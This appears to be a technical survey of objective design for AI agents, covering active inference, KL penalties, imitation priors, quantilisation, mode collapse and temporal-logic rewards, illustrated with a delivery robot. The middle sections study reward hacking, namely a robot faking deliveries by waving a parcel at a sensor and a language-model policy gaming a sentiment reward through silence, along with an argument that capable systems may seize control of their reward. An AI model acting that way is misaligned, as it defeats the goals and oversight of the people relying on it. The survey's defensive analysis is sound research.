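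*Active inference* comes from neuroscience, where Karl Friston and others developed it as a theory of how brains perceive and act. An active inference agent has a *generative model*, a probabilistic model of how the world produces its observations, and the designer writes preferred observations into this model. According to *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (2025), active inference is an attempt to do without the notion of reward. In *Spike-based Belief Propagation in Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, Adamiat, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a car that is too weak to drive straight up a hill and must first back up the opposite slope to gain speed. They specify the preferred future observations and use a program to infer the engine forces that would produce them.

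Millidge, Seth and colleagues (2020) argue in *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference* that the two approaches differ mainly in how they encode value. Control as inference encodes it in an added optimality variable, and the rest of the model can describe the world accurately. Active inference encodes it in the model of the world itself, by giving preferred observations a higher probability than an accurate forecast would.

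This matters to anyone checking the system. Suppose an engineer finds that the robot's model assigns a 95% probability to arriving with dry wheels. In a control-as-inference model, this number is a forecast that she can compare with the robot's log. In an active inference model of the kind Millidge and colleagues describe, it could be a forecast, a preference or a mixture of both. Designers can avoid the confusion by keeping preferences as a separate factor. *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* (Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues, 2026) does this by multiplying a predictive model by a preference distribution, which it treats as an exponentiated reward.

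They also show that a preference distribution does not determine behaviour on its own. Plain inference with their combined model amounts to KL control, but with an added term that penalises random choices of action, it maximises expected reward. If both of the delivery robot's routes were equally likely beforehand, adding this term would raise the share of wet crossings from 88% to 100% without changing the preferences. Adding further terms gives the objective that active inference agents use for planning.

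### What expected free energy adds

That objective is called *expected free energy*, and the agent tries to make it as small as possible. Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries write it as

expected free energy = risk + ambiguity − novelty.

*Risk* is the KL divergence between the distribution of outcomes a plan is likely to produce and the preferred distribution. *Ambiguity* is how unpredictable the observations would be even if the agent knew the true state, so a robot with a camera has a reason to avoid dark corridors. *Novelty* is how much the agent expects to learn about fixed but unknown facts, such as how slippery the floor is.

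Suppose the delivery robot assigns equal probability to the floor being slippery or safe, and can find out which by taking one extra step to test it. The test provides ln 2, or about 0.69, nats of information. At β = 2, the extra step reduces preference by 0.5 nats, so, other things being equal, the robot will test the floor, even if it would take the dry route whatever the result. A robot that maximises expected reward would test the floor only if the result might lead it to a better route. At β = 1, the step reduces preference by 1 nat, and neither robot would test the floor just to gain information.

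A test has no further value once a robot knows the answer. Nuijten and de Vries (2026), in *Planning with Expected Free Energy in Learned World Models*, point out that expected free energy cannot be written as a reward, because the information gain depends on the agent's beliefs. A designer could get round this by including those beliefs in the state, but the reward would then no longer describe the outside world.

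Nuijten and de Vries tested the information terms on four simulated control tasks. The agent had to learn from scratch how each system moved, and the reward was the same everywhere except near the goal. They compared their agent with a version that had the preferences but no information terms. They also ran PETS, an established planning method, with an exploration bonus whose weight they tuned for each task. The table gives the average share of time at the goal in the tenth episode.

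| Task | With information terms | Preferences only | PETS with tuned bonus | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swing a pendulum upright | 75% | 0% | 27% | 3% |
| Drive a weak car up a hill | 38% | 0% | 33% | 32% |
| Swing a two-part arm above a line | 21% | 0% | 13% | 3% |
| Swing up a pole on a cart | 89% | 89% | 42% | 5% |

On three tasks, the agent without information terms did worse than random actions. When the goal was too far ahead for its plans to reach, every plan looked equally good, so it stayed near the start. The pole task was different because random pushes often swing the pole upright, so the agent saw the goal without looking for it. The car task is weak evidence of the agent's advantage over other methods, since random actions did almost as well.

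The agent also became less curious as it learned. After one episode with the pendulum, the typical information gain was 0.105 nats in places the agent had not visited and 0.038 nats in places it had. By the tenth episode, the information terms added only about 0.03 nats per step, and the agent's behavior depended mostly on the preferences.

The designers still had to choose how strong to make the preferences. Making all preferences twice as strong has the same effect as halving the weight on information. One setting worked for all four tasks, whereas the best weight for the PETS bonus ranged from 0 to 10. But these are small simulations, and Nuijten and de Vries expect the right setting to change on larger problems.

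### Are preferences just rewards?

Critics object that active inference has only renamed the reward. Imohiosen, Watson and Peters (2020), in *Active Inference or Control as Inference?*, show that active inference is equivalent to control as inference in partially observed systems, if the designer defines the cost in terms of observations. They also treat the optimality variable as only a way to write a general cost as a probability. Shin, Kim and Hwang (2021), in *Prior Preference Learning from Experts*, treat expected free energy as the negative of a value function. They learn the preferences from experts' behaviour, much as others infer rewards from demonstrations.

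Some supporters of active inference accept part of the objection. *Active inference* (2019), which compares the approach with reinforcement learning, concedes that a reward can be read as the logarithm of a preference, and vice versa. For example, preferring that 95% of deliveries arrive dry and 5% wet corresponds to giving a dry delivery a reward ln 19, or about 2.9, higher than a wet one. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) even describes expected free energy as information gain with added "costs or constraints".

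Their reply is that matching a distribution differs from maximising a reward. Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021), in *Understanding the origin of information-seeking exploration in probabilistic objectives for control*, make this precise by comparing two objectives for the same preferences. An *evidence objective* maximises the average log-probability that the preferences give to what happens. For the 95% and 5% preference, this is

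(1 − p) ln 0.95 + p ln 0.05,

where p is the share of wet deliveries. The expression is largest at p = 0, so the robot always takes the dry route. A *divergence objective* minimises the KL divergence between the outcomes and the preferences, and the best choice is p = 0.05.

The divergence objective differs by one term, which rewards the agent for keeping a wide spread of possible outcomes. Millidge and colleagues show that when observations depend on hidden facts, this term includes a reward for learning about those facts. The term may also explain why, when one option pays off 90% of the time and another 10%, people often pick the worse option about 10% of the time, which means they win 82% of rounds instead of 90%. Millidge and colleagues suggest that the extra exploration may make up for this loss in environments that change.

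The reply successfully defends the objective, because a divergence, like other regularised objectives, can single out a mixture of routes and an ordinary reward cannot. But it doesn't show that designers can do without rewards. Nuijten and de Vries, for example, built their agent's preferences by exponentiating the same reward function they gave the competing methods. If the building's owner forgets to include the wet floor in her preferences, the robot will cross it, just as it would if she had left it out of a reward.

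Matching also requires the owner to mean her percentages literally. Under the divergence objective, a robot that never crosses the wet floor does worse than one that crosses on exactly 5% of deliveries, even if she meant 5% only as an upper limit.

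## How trajectory priors fail

Designers often use a reference prior to limit the effect of mistakes in the reward, because it keeps the system near familiar behaviour. But it gives weak protection against a rare trajectory that the reward badly overrates. Suppose the delivery robot can wave its parcel at the customer's door sensor until the sensor records three deliveries, then carry the parcel away. This takes 10 steps, so it returns 30 − 10 = 20. The base policy assigns this trajectory a probability of 0.001, the wet route 0.05 and the dry route 0.949.

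By the reweighting formula, the best policy uses the trick on about 8% of trips at β = 4 and about 86% at β = 2. Raising β to 10 would cut that share to 0.6%, but it would also keep the robot close to the base policy even where the reward is right.

A robot that always used the trick would have a KL divergence of ln(1/0.001), or 6.9 nats. KL divergence measures how unlikely behaviour is under the prior, not how harmful it is. If couriers hold a door open for a stranger on one trip in 1,000, a robot that did so on every trip would have the same divergence.

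### Staying close to an imitation

Honest couriers would never use the trick, so a perfect description of their behavior would give it a probability of zero. Any policy that used it even once in a million trips would have an infinite divergence from that description, which no finite reward could justify. But designers rarely know the true probabilities, so they use a model that predicts what couriers do, just as a pretrained language model predicts what people write. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that replacing the true probabilities with a model's predictions removes much of the protection.

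If the couriers take the wet route on 5% of trips, as before, their divergence from the base policy above is only 0.001 nats, so the policy imitates them very well by the usual standard. A robot that always uses the trick diverges from the base policy by 6.9 nats, but its divergence from the couriers is infinite. Training an imitator makes the couriers' divergence from the imitator small, but does not limit the robot's divergence from the couriers.

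Cohen and colleagues prove that giving the imitator more data showing that couriers don't cheat helps very little in new situations. They study an ideal imitator that considers every computer program that could be producing the demonstrator's actions. The imitator gives each n-bit program a starting weight of 2⁻ⁿ, then adjusts the weights according to how well each program has predicted the actions so far.

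For any program that predicts the couriers well, a slightly longer program makes the same predictions until some event that has never happened, such as snow in the depot, and then predicts whichever actions earn the most reward. If the addition takes 20 bits, the longer program starts with about a millionth of the original's weight. Both programs have predicted every past action equally well, so past data doesn't change that ratio. When it snows, the imitator assigns at least about a millionth of its probability to reward-seeking behaviour. The robot can then adopt that behaviour for a penalty of at most 20 bits, or about 14 nats.

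The theorem says that after any unprecedented event E, some policy can come as close as one likes to the best achievable value, with a KL divergence in bits of at most

d + K(U) + K(E) + K(vξ).

In the bound, K is the length of the shortest program that computes something, U is the stated utility, v is the value the policy has to exceed, ξ is the probability that the imitator gave to the history so far, and d is a small constant. The bound does not depend on how carefully the demonstrators behaved. More data leaves fewer simple novelties, which raises K(E), but extremely slowly. The result is alarming only if near-maximal reward is dangerous, and Cohen and colleagues think it is for a system that can take control of its own reward.

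An experiment with the language model Mixtral-8x7B tested part of the argument. A trained policy played a teacher in a written conversation, and the original model played the student. The reward was a sentiment classifier's score, from 0 to 1, for how positive the student's replies were. The policy had a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

The policy learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned 0.5, and silence left room for many replies. It used most of its budget on the first few silences. After that, the base model predicted more silence, so staying silent used almost none of the budget. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it rated the base model's teaching better than the 20-nat policy's 89% of the time, and better than the 10-nat policy's 85%.

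A budget of 10 nats corresponds to behaviour with a probability of about 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even 1 in 22,000 real teachers would stay silent when a student says "I didn't want to bother you", so the policy was probably further from people than from the model. With the same total budget, longer conversations had at least as large a share of empty replies, which is a reason to monitor total divergence rather than divergence per token. The wider argument depends on high-reward behaviour usually being simple, which the experiment does not show, and Mixtral is only a rough substitute for an ideal imitator.

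Limiting *total variation distance*, the amount of probability that a policy moves away from the prior, instead of KL divergence would be worse. A limit of 0.05 would let the robot use the trick on 5% of trips even if the prior described the couriers perfectly.

The proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator that asks for help. It keeps every model of the demonstrator that is still plausible and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. Suppose three models of the couriers remain:

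| Model | Wet | Dry | Trick |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6% | 94% | 0% |
| B | 5% | 94.9% | 0.1% |
| C | 4% | 96% | 0% |
| Pessimistic imitator | 4% | 94% | 0% |

The imitator's probabilities add up to 98%, and it asks a person what to do in the other 2% of cases. If the true description of the couriers is among the plausible models, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the couriers do. A policy within 10 nats of the imitator is therefore also within 10 nats of the couriers. Cohen and colleagues summarise the change as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

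An imitator that asks for help does so less often over time, but nobody has a practical way to compute one for a large model. This approach also rules out good ideas that no demonstrator could plausibly have had.

### Errors with heavy tails

How much a KL penalty helps also depends on how extreme the reward's errors can be. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the stated reward as the true value plus an error. The error is *heavy-tailed* if the probability that it exceeds t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows.

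Suppose that under the base policy, the chance that the reward overstates an output's value by more than t is 1/t². Errors above 1,000 then occur once in a million outputs. A policy that produces such outputs 1% of the time, and otherwise matches the base policy, raises the average reward by more than 10 while diverging from the base policy by only 0.08 nats. If it instead produces errors above a million on one output in 100,000, it raises the average reward just as much, and the divergence falls to 0.00015 nats. The policy can therefore get a large reward with almost no divergence, even though its outputs are on average hardly better than the base policy's.

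If the chance of an error above t were e⁻ᵗ, a *light* tail, producing errors above 1,000 on 1% of outputs would require about 10 nats of divergence from the prior, and seeking larger errors would not reduce the divergence needed. Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises true value without limit. They doubt that errors are independent in practice.

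Capping the reward prevents the extreme result for heavy tails but not the sensor trick, whose return is only 20. However, a robot that always uses the trick is still penalized for diverging from the prior by 6.9 nats.

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found mostly light-tailed scores. They also searched for text that one of the models, Starling 7B-alpha, would score very highly. Using the best text they found on 1% of outputs would have required a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. Heavy-tailed errors therefore seem to be more a risk for future rewards than an explanation of failures in these models.

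### Quantilisation

A *quantiliser* ranks the base policy's behaviour by stated reward and picks at random from the top fraction q. Jessica Taylor proposed the method at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *New paper* (2015) motivates it with the example of a system that has to make money on the stock market and whose objective ignores whether it causes a crash.

With q = 0.1, the delivery robot draws from the top 10% of the base policy's trips. These are all the trips that use the trick (0.1%), all the wet ones (5%) and enough dry ones to make up the remaining 4.9%. The robot therefore uses the trick on 1% of trips, the wet route on 50% and the dry route on 49%. The returns affect these percentages only through their order, so the trick would stay at 1% even if it returned 20 million.

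A q-quantiliser can make no behaviour more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the base policy. If hidden costs are never negative and average k under the base policy, they average at most k/q under the quantiliser. A KL limit is looser. A 0.1-quantiliser's KL divergence from the base policy is at most ln 10, or about 2.3 nats, but a policy with a KL limit of 2.3 nats could use the trick on 43% of trips.

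Suppose a crossing is as bad as 5 extra steps and the trick's 30 points for deliveries are worthless. The base policy's average hidden cost is then 0.28, and the quantiliser's is 2.8, exactly the maximum. Copying the base policy gives an average true return of 1.94. The quantiliser does worse, at 1.38, but avoids the disaster of the KL-penalised policy, which averages −8.4 at β = 2.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, found a similar pattern in three simulated tasks with deliberately misleading rewards. In all three, quantilisers achieved more of the true goal than systems that maximised the stated reward. But they clearly beat imitation only in making a one-legged robot hop, and only with q = 0.01. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks, including a pinball game, the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied.

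Carey also showed that the guarantee fails if the stated reward for a behaviour can be too low by any amount, as well as too high. Large hidden benefits may then offset large hidden harms in the base policy's average, while the quantiliser may select only the harmful behaviour.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilising to picking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple, which is usually safe. The comparison assumes that good behaviour is common enough to find. If only one base trajectory in a million solves a problem, solving it reliably requires q to be about a millionth, which raises the limit on hidden cost to a million times the base policy's. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that limiting optimisation in this way is an inefficient safeguard because it restricts all of a system's planning, including the harmless part.

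The limit also has to apply to whole trajectories. If a robot quantilised each of 20 decisions separately with q = 0.5, it could make one sequence about a million times more likely than it is under the prior. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to tasks with many steps and gives a polynomial-time algorithm.

### Loss of variety

Even with a correct reward, a KL-penalised system may produce much less varied behaviour than its base policy. This matters when people want several designs or hypotheses, or when a program can check many attempts and keep one that works. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) attribute much of the loss of variety to the objective itself, which would favour narrow behaviour even with perfect training.

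The reweighting formula can turn a small difference in reward into a huge difference in probability. If two essays start out equally likely and one scores 0.1 higher, then at β = 0.001, a value that GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common, the higher-scoring one becomes about 10⁴³ times as likely. The other essay keeps a probability of only about 10⁻⁴³, which makes no practical difference. This weakens the argument in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) that a KL penalty prevents collapse because every output keeps some probability.

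When two outputs earn the same reward, the ratio of their probabilities stays as it was under the base policy, whatever β is, so a rare correct answer remains less likely than a common one with the same reward. If the couriers use one dry route 20 times as often as another equally good one, the robot will too.

GX-Chen and colleagues trained a small language model to output either 1 or 2, rewarding both equally. All but one of the ordinary runs collapsed to a single answer, usually 1, which the base model preferred. The formula predicts only that the original preference will persist, so training probably narrowed the outputs further. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* also attributes such collapse to maximising expected return itself, rather than to weak regularisation or too little exploration.

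*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) explains how a low β can push a model towards a few valid outputs. Suppose correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, and a base model gives three correct answers probabilities of 10%, 22% and 18%. The *filtered model* discards the wrong answers and rescales the rest to 20%, 44% and 36%. Without a KL penalty, a model that always gives the same correct answer scores as well as the filtered model. With a penalty, the best policy approaches the filtered model as β falls towards zero, so in theory a low β preserves variety among correct answers.

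But a real network may be unable to represent the filtered model. Training then has to choose among the policies that the network can represent, and policy B beats policy A if

(B's share of correct outputs − A's share) > β × (B's KL divergence − A's).

Suppose model A is right 90% of the time with a divergence of 1 nat, while model B has memorised a few answers and is right 99% of the time with a divergence of 4 nats. If the score is accuracy minus β times divergence, B scores higher whenever β is below 0.03. A language model can easily memorise one correct output, but to match the filtered model it must get the probabilities right at every branching point.

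Dymetman demonstrated this with sequences of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2, that count as valid if the first and last symbols match. The model could see only the previous symbol, so it had no direct way to make the last symbol match the first. At β = 0.2, it produced 000, 111 or 222 in 97% of cases. It rarely produced the other six valid sequences, which make up about half of the filtered model's output. At β = 0.1, it produced 000 alone in 97% of cases.

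The same kind of model could cover the valid sequences much better, but the version Dymetman optimised for coverage was right only about 39% of the time, compared with 35% for the base model. In this example, the limits on what the model can represent force a trade-off between variety and accuracy, which a better objective cannot remove.

### Matching the target instead

Several recent methods train a model towards an explicit target distribution. The filtered model cannot be the target under the usual KL divergence, because the divergence is infinite for any policy with some chance of a wrong answer. The *forward* KL divergence solves this by reversing the direction. It averages ln(target/policy) over the target's outputs, so it heavily penalizes a policy that gives too little probability to an answer the target includes.

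*Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) uses a family of measures between the two directions, which lets developers choose how much precision to give up for variety. On a Lean theorem-proving benchmark, its method covered more problems than any earlier method in the comparison. *FlowRL* (2025) trains a model to match the full distribution of rewards, and reports average improvements on mathematics benchmarks of 10.0% over GRPO and 5.1% over PPO, two standard reinforcement learning algorithms.

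*TMPO* (2026) applies trajectory matching to diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. If the forward divergence is δ, no trajectory's probability can differ from its target by more than √(δ/2). This guarantee is weak for rare outputs. At a divergence of 0.04 nats, the bound is 0.14, and an output's probability could fall from 1% to 0.01%.

GX-Chen and colleagues keep the usual algorithm and change the rewards. Their method, MARA, gives every output above a quality threshold a bonus that cancels its lower prior probability, so that all good outputs become equally likely. In a test of creative answers, one version produced an average of 4.62 distinct answers per question, compared with 3.88 for the same algorithm without MARA and 4.01 for the base model. It also scored higher on a reward model not used in its training, but its answers were still less varied in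 meaning than the base model's, by one measure.

MARA adds variety only among outputs whose reward reaches a set threshold. With a threshold of 2, the delivery robot would use the wet route, the dry route and the sensor trick on a third of its trips each. At β = 4, this would raise the trick's share from 8% to 33%.

More variety doesn't always improve results either. In *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), penalizing the usual KL divergence from the base model worked better for mathematics than penalizing forward KL, probably because forward KL kept the outputs too random. Penalizing forward KL from the base model is a different objective from matching a filtered target, so this finding doesn't contradict the results for target matching.

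### Does reinforcement learning only reweight the base model?

The reweighting formula raises the question of whether reinforcement learning improves language models mostly by making them favour answers they could already produce. Dymetman cites studies in which training raised the chance that a single attempt was correct but lowered the chance that at least one of many attempts was correct, sometimes below the base model's. We would expect this if training concentrated probability on a few solutions the model could already produce.

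In *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026) tested a strong version of this view, that the gains come from making a model more confident in outputs to which it already assigns high probability. They used the same training procedure with two rewards, the correctness of the answer and the probability that the base model gave to the text. Training with the second reward is called *sharpening*.

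On a standard set of 500 mathematics problems, the language model Qwen2.5-3B started at 58.3%. Training on correctness raised this to 66.9%. Sharpening raised it to 63.5% at the best checkpoint, but the score then collapsed to 19.6%. The collapse came from successful optimisation, because each extra word fragment can only lower a text's probability, and so the sharpened model learned to write ever shorter answers. When the researchers fixed the length, the sharpened model ended at 60.0%.

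Beam search, a way of sharpening without training that looks for high-probability text while the model writes, scored 69.2% on the same problems, more than training on correctness. But on harder competition problems with a newer model, beam search did worse than ordinary sampling, while training on correctness gave consistent gains. Training on correctness also raised the chance of at least one correct answer in several attempts, contrary to the studies that Dymetman cites.

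These results are good evidence that confidence alone does not explain the gains, at least for models of 3 to 4 billion parameters on mathematics. They do not rule out reweighting by correctness, which is what the formula describes. Suppose a base model solves a problem once in a million attempts. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and β = 0.05, the best policy solves it 99.8% of the time. This policy only reweights the base model's outputs, but users would see a new ability. Training may not find it, however, because a correct answer earns no reward until the model has produced one.

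## Objectives written in temporal logic

Rewards, costs and priors all need numbers, but the building's owner may have only a rule, such as "deliver the parcel, and never cross the wet floor before the warning light is off." *Linear temporal logic* (LTL) lets her write the rule as a formula that each trajectory either satisfies or violates. The delivery robot's objective is then to maximize the probability of satisfying the formula.

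Computer scientists developed linear temporal logic (LTL) in the 1970s to specify how programs should behave. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) explains that reinforcement learning researchers later became interested in LTL because it is difficult to turn a desired behaviour into rewards. Some standard tasks can be stated very briefly in LTL. For example, the task of balancing a pole on a cart is "always upright".

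### Writing the rule in symbols

A formula starts from *propositions*, which are true or false at each step. Let d mean that the robot delivers the parcel, w that it is on the wet floor, and o that the light is off. The symbols ¬, ∧, ∨ and → stand for "not", "and", "or" and "implies". LTL adds four operators about time:

- G a ("always"): a is true now and at every later step.
- F a ("eventually"): a is true now or at some later step.
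- X a ("next"): a is true at the next step.
- a U b ("until"): b is true now or at some later step, and a is true at every step before that.

Designers can nest these operators. F G a means that a is always true from some point on, and G F d means that the robot will always make another delivery.

A natural first attempt at the owner's rule is F d ∧ (¬w U o). But "until" requires the light to go off at some point. If the light stays on forever, a robot that sensibly takes the dry route violates the formula. Adding "or never cross at all" solves this:

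F d ∧ ((¬w U o) ∨ G ¬w).

The corrected formula lets the robot cross at any time after the light has first gone off, even if the light has come back on. If the owner wants the robot off the wet floor whenever the light is on, she needs F d ∧ G(w → o). The table shows which of three successful deliveries satisfy each of the three formulas.

| Delivery | F d ∧ (¬w U o) | F d ∧ ((¬w U o) ∨ G ¬w) | F d ∧ G(w → o) |
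|---|---|---|---|
| Dry route, light always on | Violates | Satisfies | Satisfies |
| Wet route, light off throughout | Satisfies | Satisfies | Satisfies |
| Wet route after the light has gone off and come back on | Satisfies | Satisfies | Violates |

The English sentence rules out the first formula but fits the other two. Suppose the owner chooses the middle one, because the light comes back on only to remind the cleaners.

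### From a formula to a reward

To apply this formula, a program has to remember whether the light has ever been off. It can use an *automaton*, which has a finite number of memory states and rules for moving between them. The robot's task ends on delivery, so four memory states are enough:

- *Waiting*, the starting state, means that the light has not yet been off. If the robot steps on the wet floor with the light on, the automaton moves to *failed*. If the light goes off, it moves to *clear*.
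- *Clear* means that the light has been off at least once, so the robot may cross.
- *Done* follows a delivery from either *waiting* or *clear*.
- *Failed* is permanent. Like *done*, it ends the task.

A *reward machine* is an automaton that also outputs a reward at each step. If this one outputs 1 when it first reaches *done* and 0 at every other step, the undiscounted return is 1 when the trajectory satisfies the formula and 0 when it doesn't. The expected return is therefore the probability of satisfying the formula.

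*Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) gives the similar example of a robot that has to fetch coffee and take it to an office without breaking any decorations. The robot earns 1 for reaching the office if the machine has recorded that it picked up coffee, and nothing otherwise. The reward depends on the past if the state includes only the robot's position, but it depends only on the latest transition if the state also includes the machine's memory. The policy needs that memory too. When the light has come back on, the delivery robot should use the wet floor as a short cut if the memory state is *clear* and avoid it if the memory state is *waiting*.

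Reward machines can also speed up learning. Because the algorithm has access to the machine's rules, it can compute the reward that a single real step would have earned from every memory state. If the robot steps onto the wet floor once with the light on, it learns that this step ends the task in *waiting* and is harmless in *clear*.

Programs can build the machine from a formula, so designers don't have to draw it themselves. *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (2018) specifies rewards as a list of formulas, each with a number that the agent receives when its trajectory so far satisfies the formula.

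The formula treats a delivery in 8 steps and one in 800 as equally good. The owner could restore the reward of −1 for each step, but if the reward for a delivery were too small, the robot might break the rule to end the task early, just as it might drop the parcel.

### Two comparisons of reward machines and LTL

In *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, Shao (2025) ranks reward machines below LTL because reward machines cannot express conditions on infinite sequences. But Subramani and colleagues, who compared 17 formats, found that each can express something the other cannot.

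These claims answer different questions. Shao asks which sets of trajectories a format can pick out, while Subramani and colleagues ask which rankings of policies it can express. The formula G F d picks out the trajectories in which deliveries never stop. No finite record can show whether a trajectory belongs to that set, and a reward machine has only the record so far when it gives a reward. However, a reward machine can rank three routes by length, which a formula cannot.

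Even for sets of trajectories, Shao's ranking has exceptions. An automaton with two memory states can check that something happens on every second step, whatever happens in between, but no LTL formula can express this. The sets matter most for proving that a robot obeys a rule, while the rankings matter more in training, because training may stop before it finds the best policy.

### What a model checker does

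A *model checker* is a program that tests a system against a formula by calculation instead of trial runs. It takes a model of the system and its environment, including the probability of each transition, and a property to test. The property often has a threshold, such as "the robot breaks the rule on at most 1% of trips". The checker combines the model with the formula's automaton, calculates the probability of reaching *failed*, and reports whether the property holds.

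Suppose the robot waits beside the wet floor for the light to go off. At each step there is a 10% chance that the light goes off and the robot crosses safely. There is also a 0.2% chance that the robot misreads the light and crosses too early. Otherwise it keeps waiting. If x is the probability that it ever crosses too early, then

x = 0.002 + 0.898x,

so x = 0.002/0.102, or about 2%. The property fails.

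When an ordinary model checker finds a violation, it usually returns one offending trajectory as a counterexample. Hartmanns and Modderman (2026), in *Path Abstraction for Markov Reward Models*, explain that a probabilistic checker may have to return a set of trajectories whose combined probability exceeds the threshold. In the example, no trajectory with an early crossing has a probability above 0.2%, but the probabilities of the seven most likely ones, in which the robot misreads the light on one of its first seven steps of waiting, add up to 1.04%. In larger models, these sets can be too big to help find the fault. Hartmanns and Modderman give computer-checked proofs for a method of looking for smaller sets.

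Related programs can construct a controller that satisfies a formula. Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026) did this for a simulated two-wheeled vehicle in *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*. Their software found a controller for 97% of the correctly translated requirements that it supported, and all of these controllers satisfied their formulas.

Such guarantees depend on the model's accuracy. If the robot misreads the light on 1% of steps instead of the assumed 0.2%, it will cross too early on about 9% of trips. The guarantees also depend on the *labelling function*, which determines which propositions are true in each state. If the robot's sensor detects puddles but misses a thin film of water, a checker could correctly prove that the robot never enters a square labelled "wet" even though it crosses wet squares every day. Rechecking the proof would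 not reveal either mistake.

### Why many formulas are hard to learn

A model checker is given the transition probabilities, but a learning system has to estimate them from experience. Yang, Littman and Carbin proved in 2021 that, for many formulas, this makes it impossible to guarantee that a limited number of samples will very likely produce a policy that satisfies the formula almost as often as the best policy does. The limit in such a guarantee could depend on the required accuracy and confidence and on the number of states and actions, but not on the unknown transition probabilities.

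The example uses two environments that differ only in what two actions do. We can picture a robot in front of a locked door with two buttons. Each press of one button opens the door with probability p, and each press of the other permanently jams it with the same probability. Otherwise nothing happens. The robot's objective is to get through the door eventually, but it doesn't know which button is which.

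Pressing the right button forever will open the door with probability 1, however small p is, while the wrong button will never open it. But until the door opens or jams, the robot has no evidence and can only guess. The chance that N presses reveal anything is at most 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. If the robot may choose wrongly with probability at most δ, it needs at least

N ≥ ln(2δ) / ln(1 − p)

presses. With δ = 0.1, this is 161 presses if p is 1% and about 1.6 million if p is one in a million. As the robot doesn't know p, no number of presses chosen in advance is enough.

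Yang and colleagues prove that the same problem affects every formula whose truth is not settled within a fixed number of steps. Examples are "eventually deliver" and "never cross", because the robot might still deliver or cross later. All formulas with a fixed horizon can be learned with the guarantee.

This is a worst-case result, so a robot may learn well in a building where nothing important is rare. In experiments with existing algorithms, the number of samples needed rose steeply as p fell.

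There are several ways around the problem. The owner can set a deadline, such as delivery within 100 steps. Plain LTL needs a separate term for each step of the deadline, so designers often use languages with a shorthand for deadlines. If the owner knows the smallest transition probability in the building, an algorithm can use it to decide how many samples to take. An algorithm can also return its best policy with a bound on how far that policy may fall short of the optimum, although the bound may be too loose to be useful.

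Discounting is another common solution. Littman, Topcu and colleagues (2017), in *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL*, give each temporal operator a constant probability of expiring at every step. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023), in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, proved that both this version of LTL and discounted reward machines can be learned with the guarantee. For any tolerance, these objectives have a horizon beyond which events can't change a trajectory's score by more than that tolerance. If getting through the door earns 1, the discount factor is 0.99 and p is one in a million, even the right button is worth only about 0.0001, so choosing the wrong one barely lowers the expected score.

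But discounting changes the goal. At a discount factor of 0.99, a penalty for crossing the wet floor 459 or more steps from now loses more than 99% of its weight, so "never cross" becomes closer to "don't cross soon". LTL can distinguish a robot that never crosses from one that hardly ever does, but a learner that sees only a limited number of trips cannot reliably do so.

### Translating plain language into formulas

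Few people can write LTL, so researchers use language models to translate instructions into it. In *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026) tested translators on three sets of instructions and counted a translation as correct only if it was logically equivalent to the intended formula. Their own translator selects from a fixed set of answers instead of generating text, and can run on a robot without an internet connection. The table gives the share of wrong translations.

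| Translator | Robot errands | Nested formulas about colours | Commands to a mine rover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 9.0% | 26.0% | 2.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra, low effort | 11.5% | 26.7% | 3.8% |
| On-board translator | 20.0% | 33.7% | 4.6% |

The rover commands combine up to three requirements from a fixed list of types, which probably explains the low error rates. The nested formulas come from a benchmark by Bayat and colleagues, who generated them at random, some with as many as 80 symbols. People would rarely ask for anything so complicated. When Bayat and colleagues tested the older Claude Opus 4.7, it translated about 68% correctly, and its accuracy fell as the formulas became more complex. It translated only 48% correctly when the instructions described where a robot should go.

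Some failures came from the English sentences rather than the models translating them. Bayat and colleagues had people review each sentence that every model failed on. The reviewers rewrote 29% of the paraphrased sentences in the benchmark, which raised average success by about 10 percentage points.

Realistic requirements also vary widely in how hard they are to translate. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, gave 15 requirements to six language models. The average success rate on the first attempt was about 75%, but it ranged from 17% to 100% across requirements. Only two of the six models translated the hardest requirement correctly in any of five attempts.

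Checking that a formula is well-formed catches few of these errors, and all three versions of the owner's rule would pass. The specialised translator in *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) produced well-formed formulas 93.7% of the time, but only 27.8% had the intended meaning.

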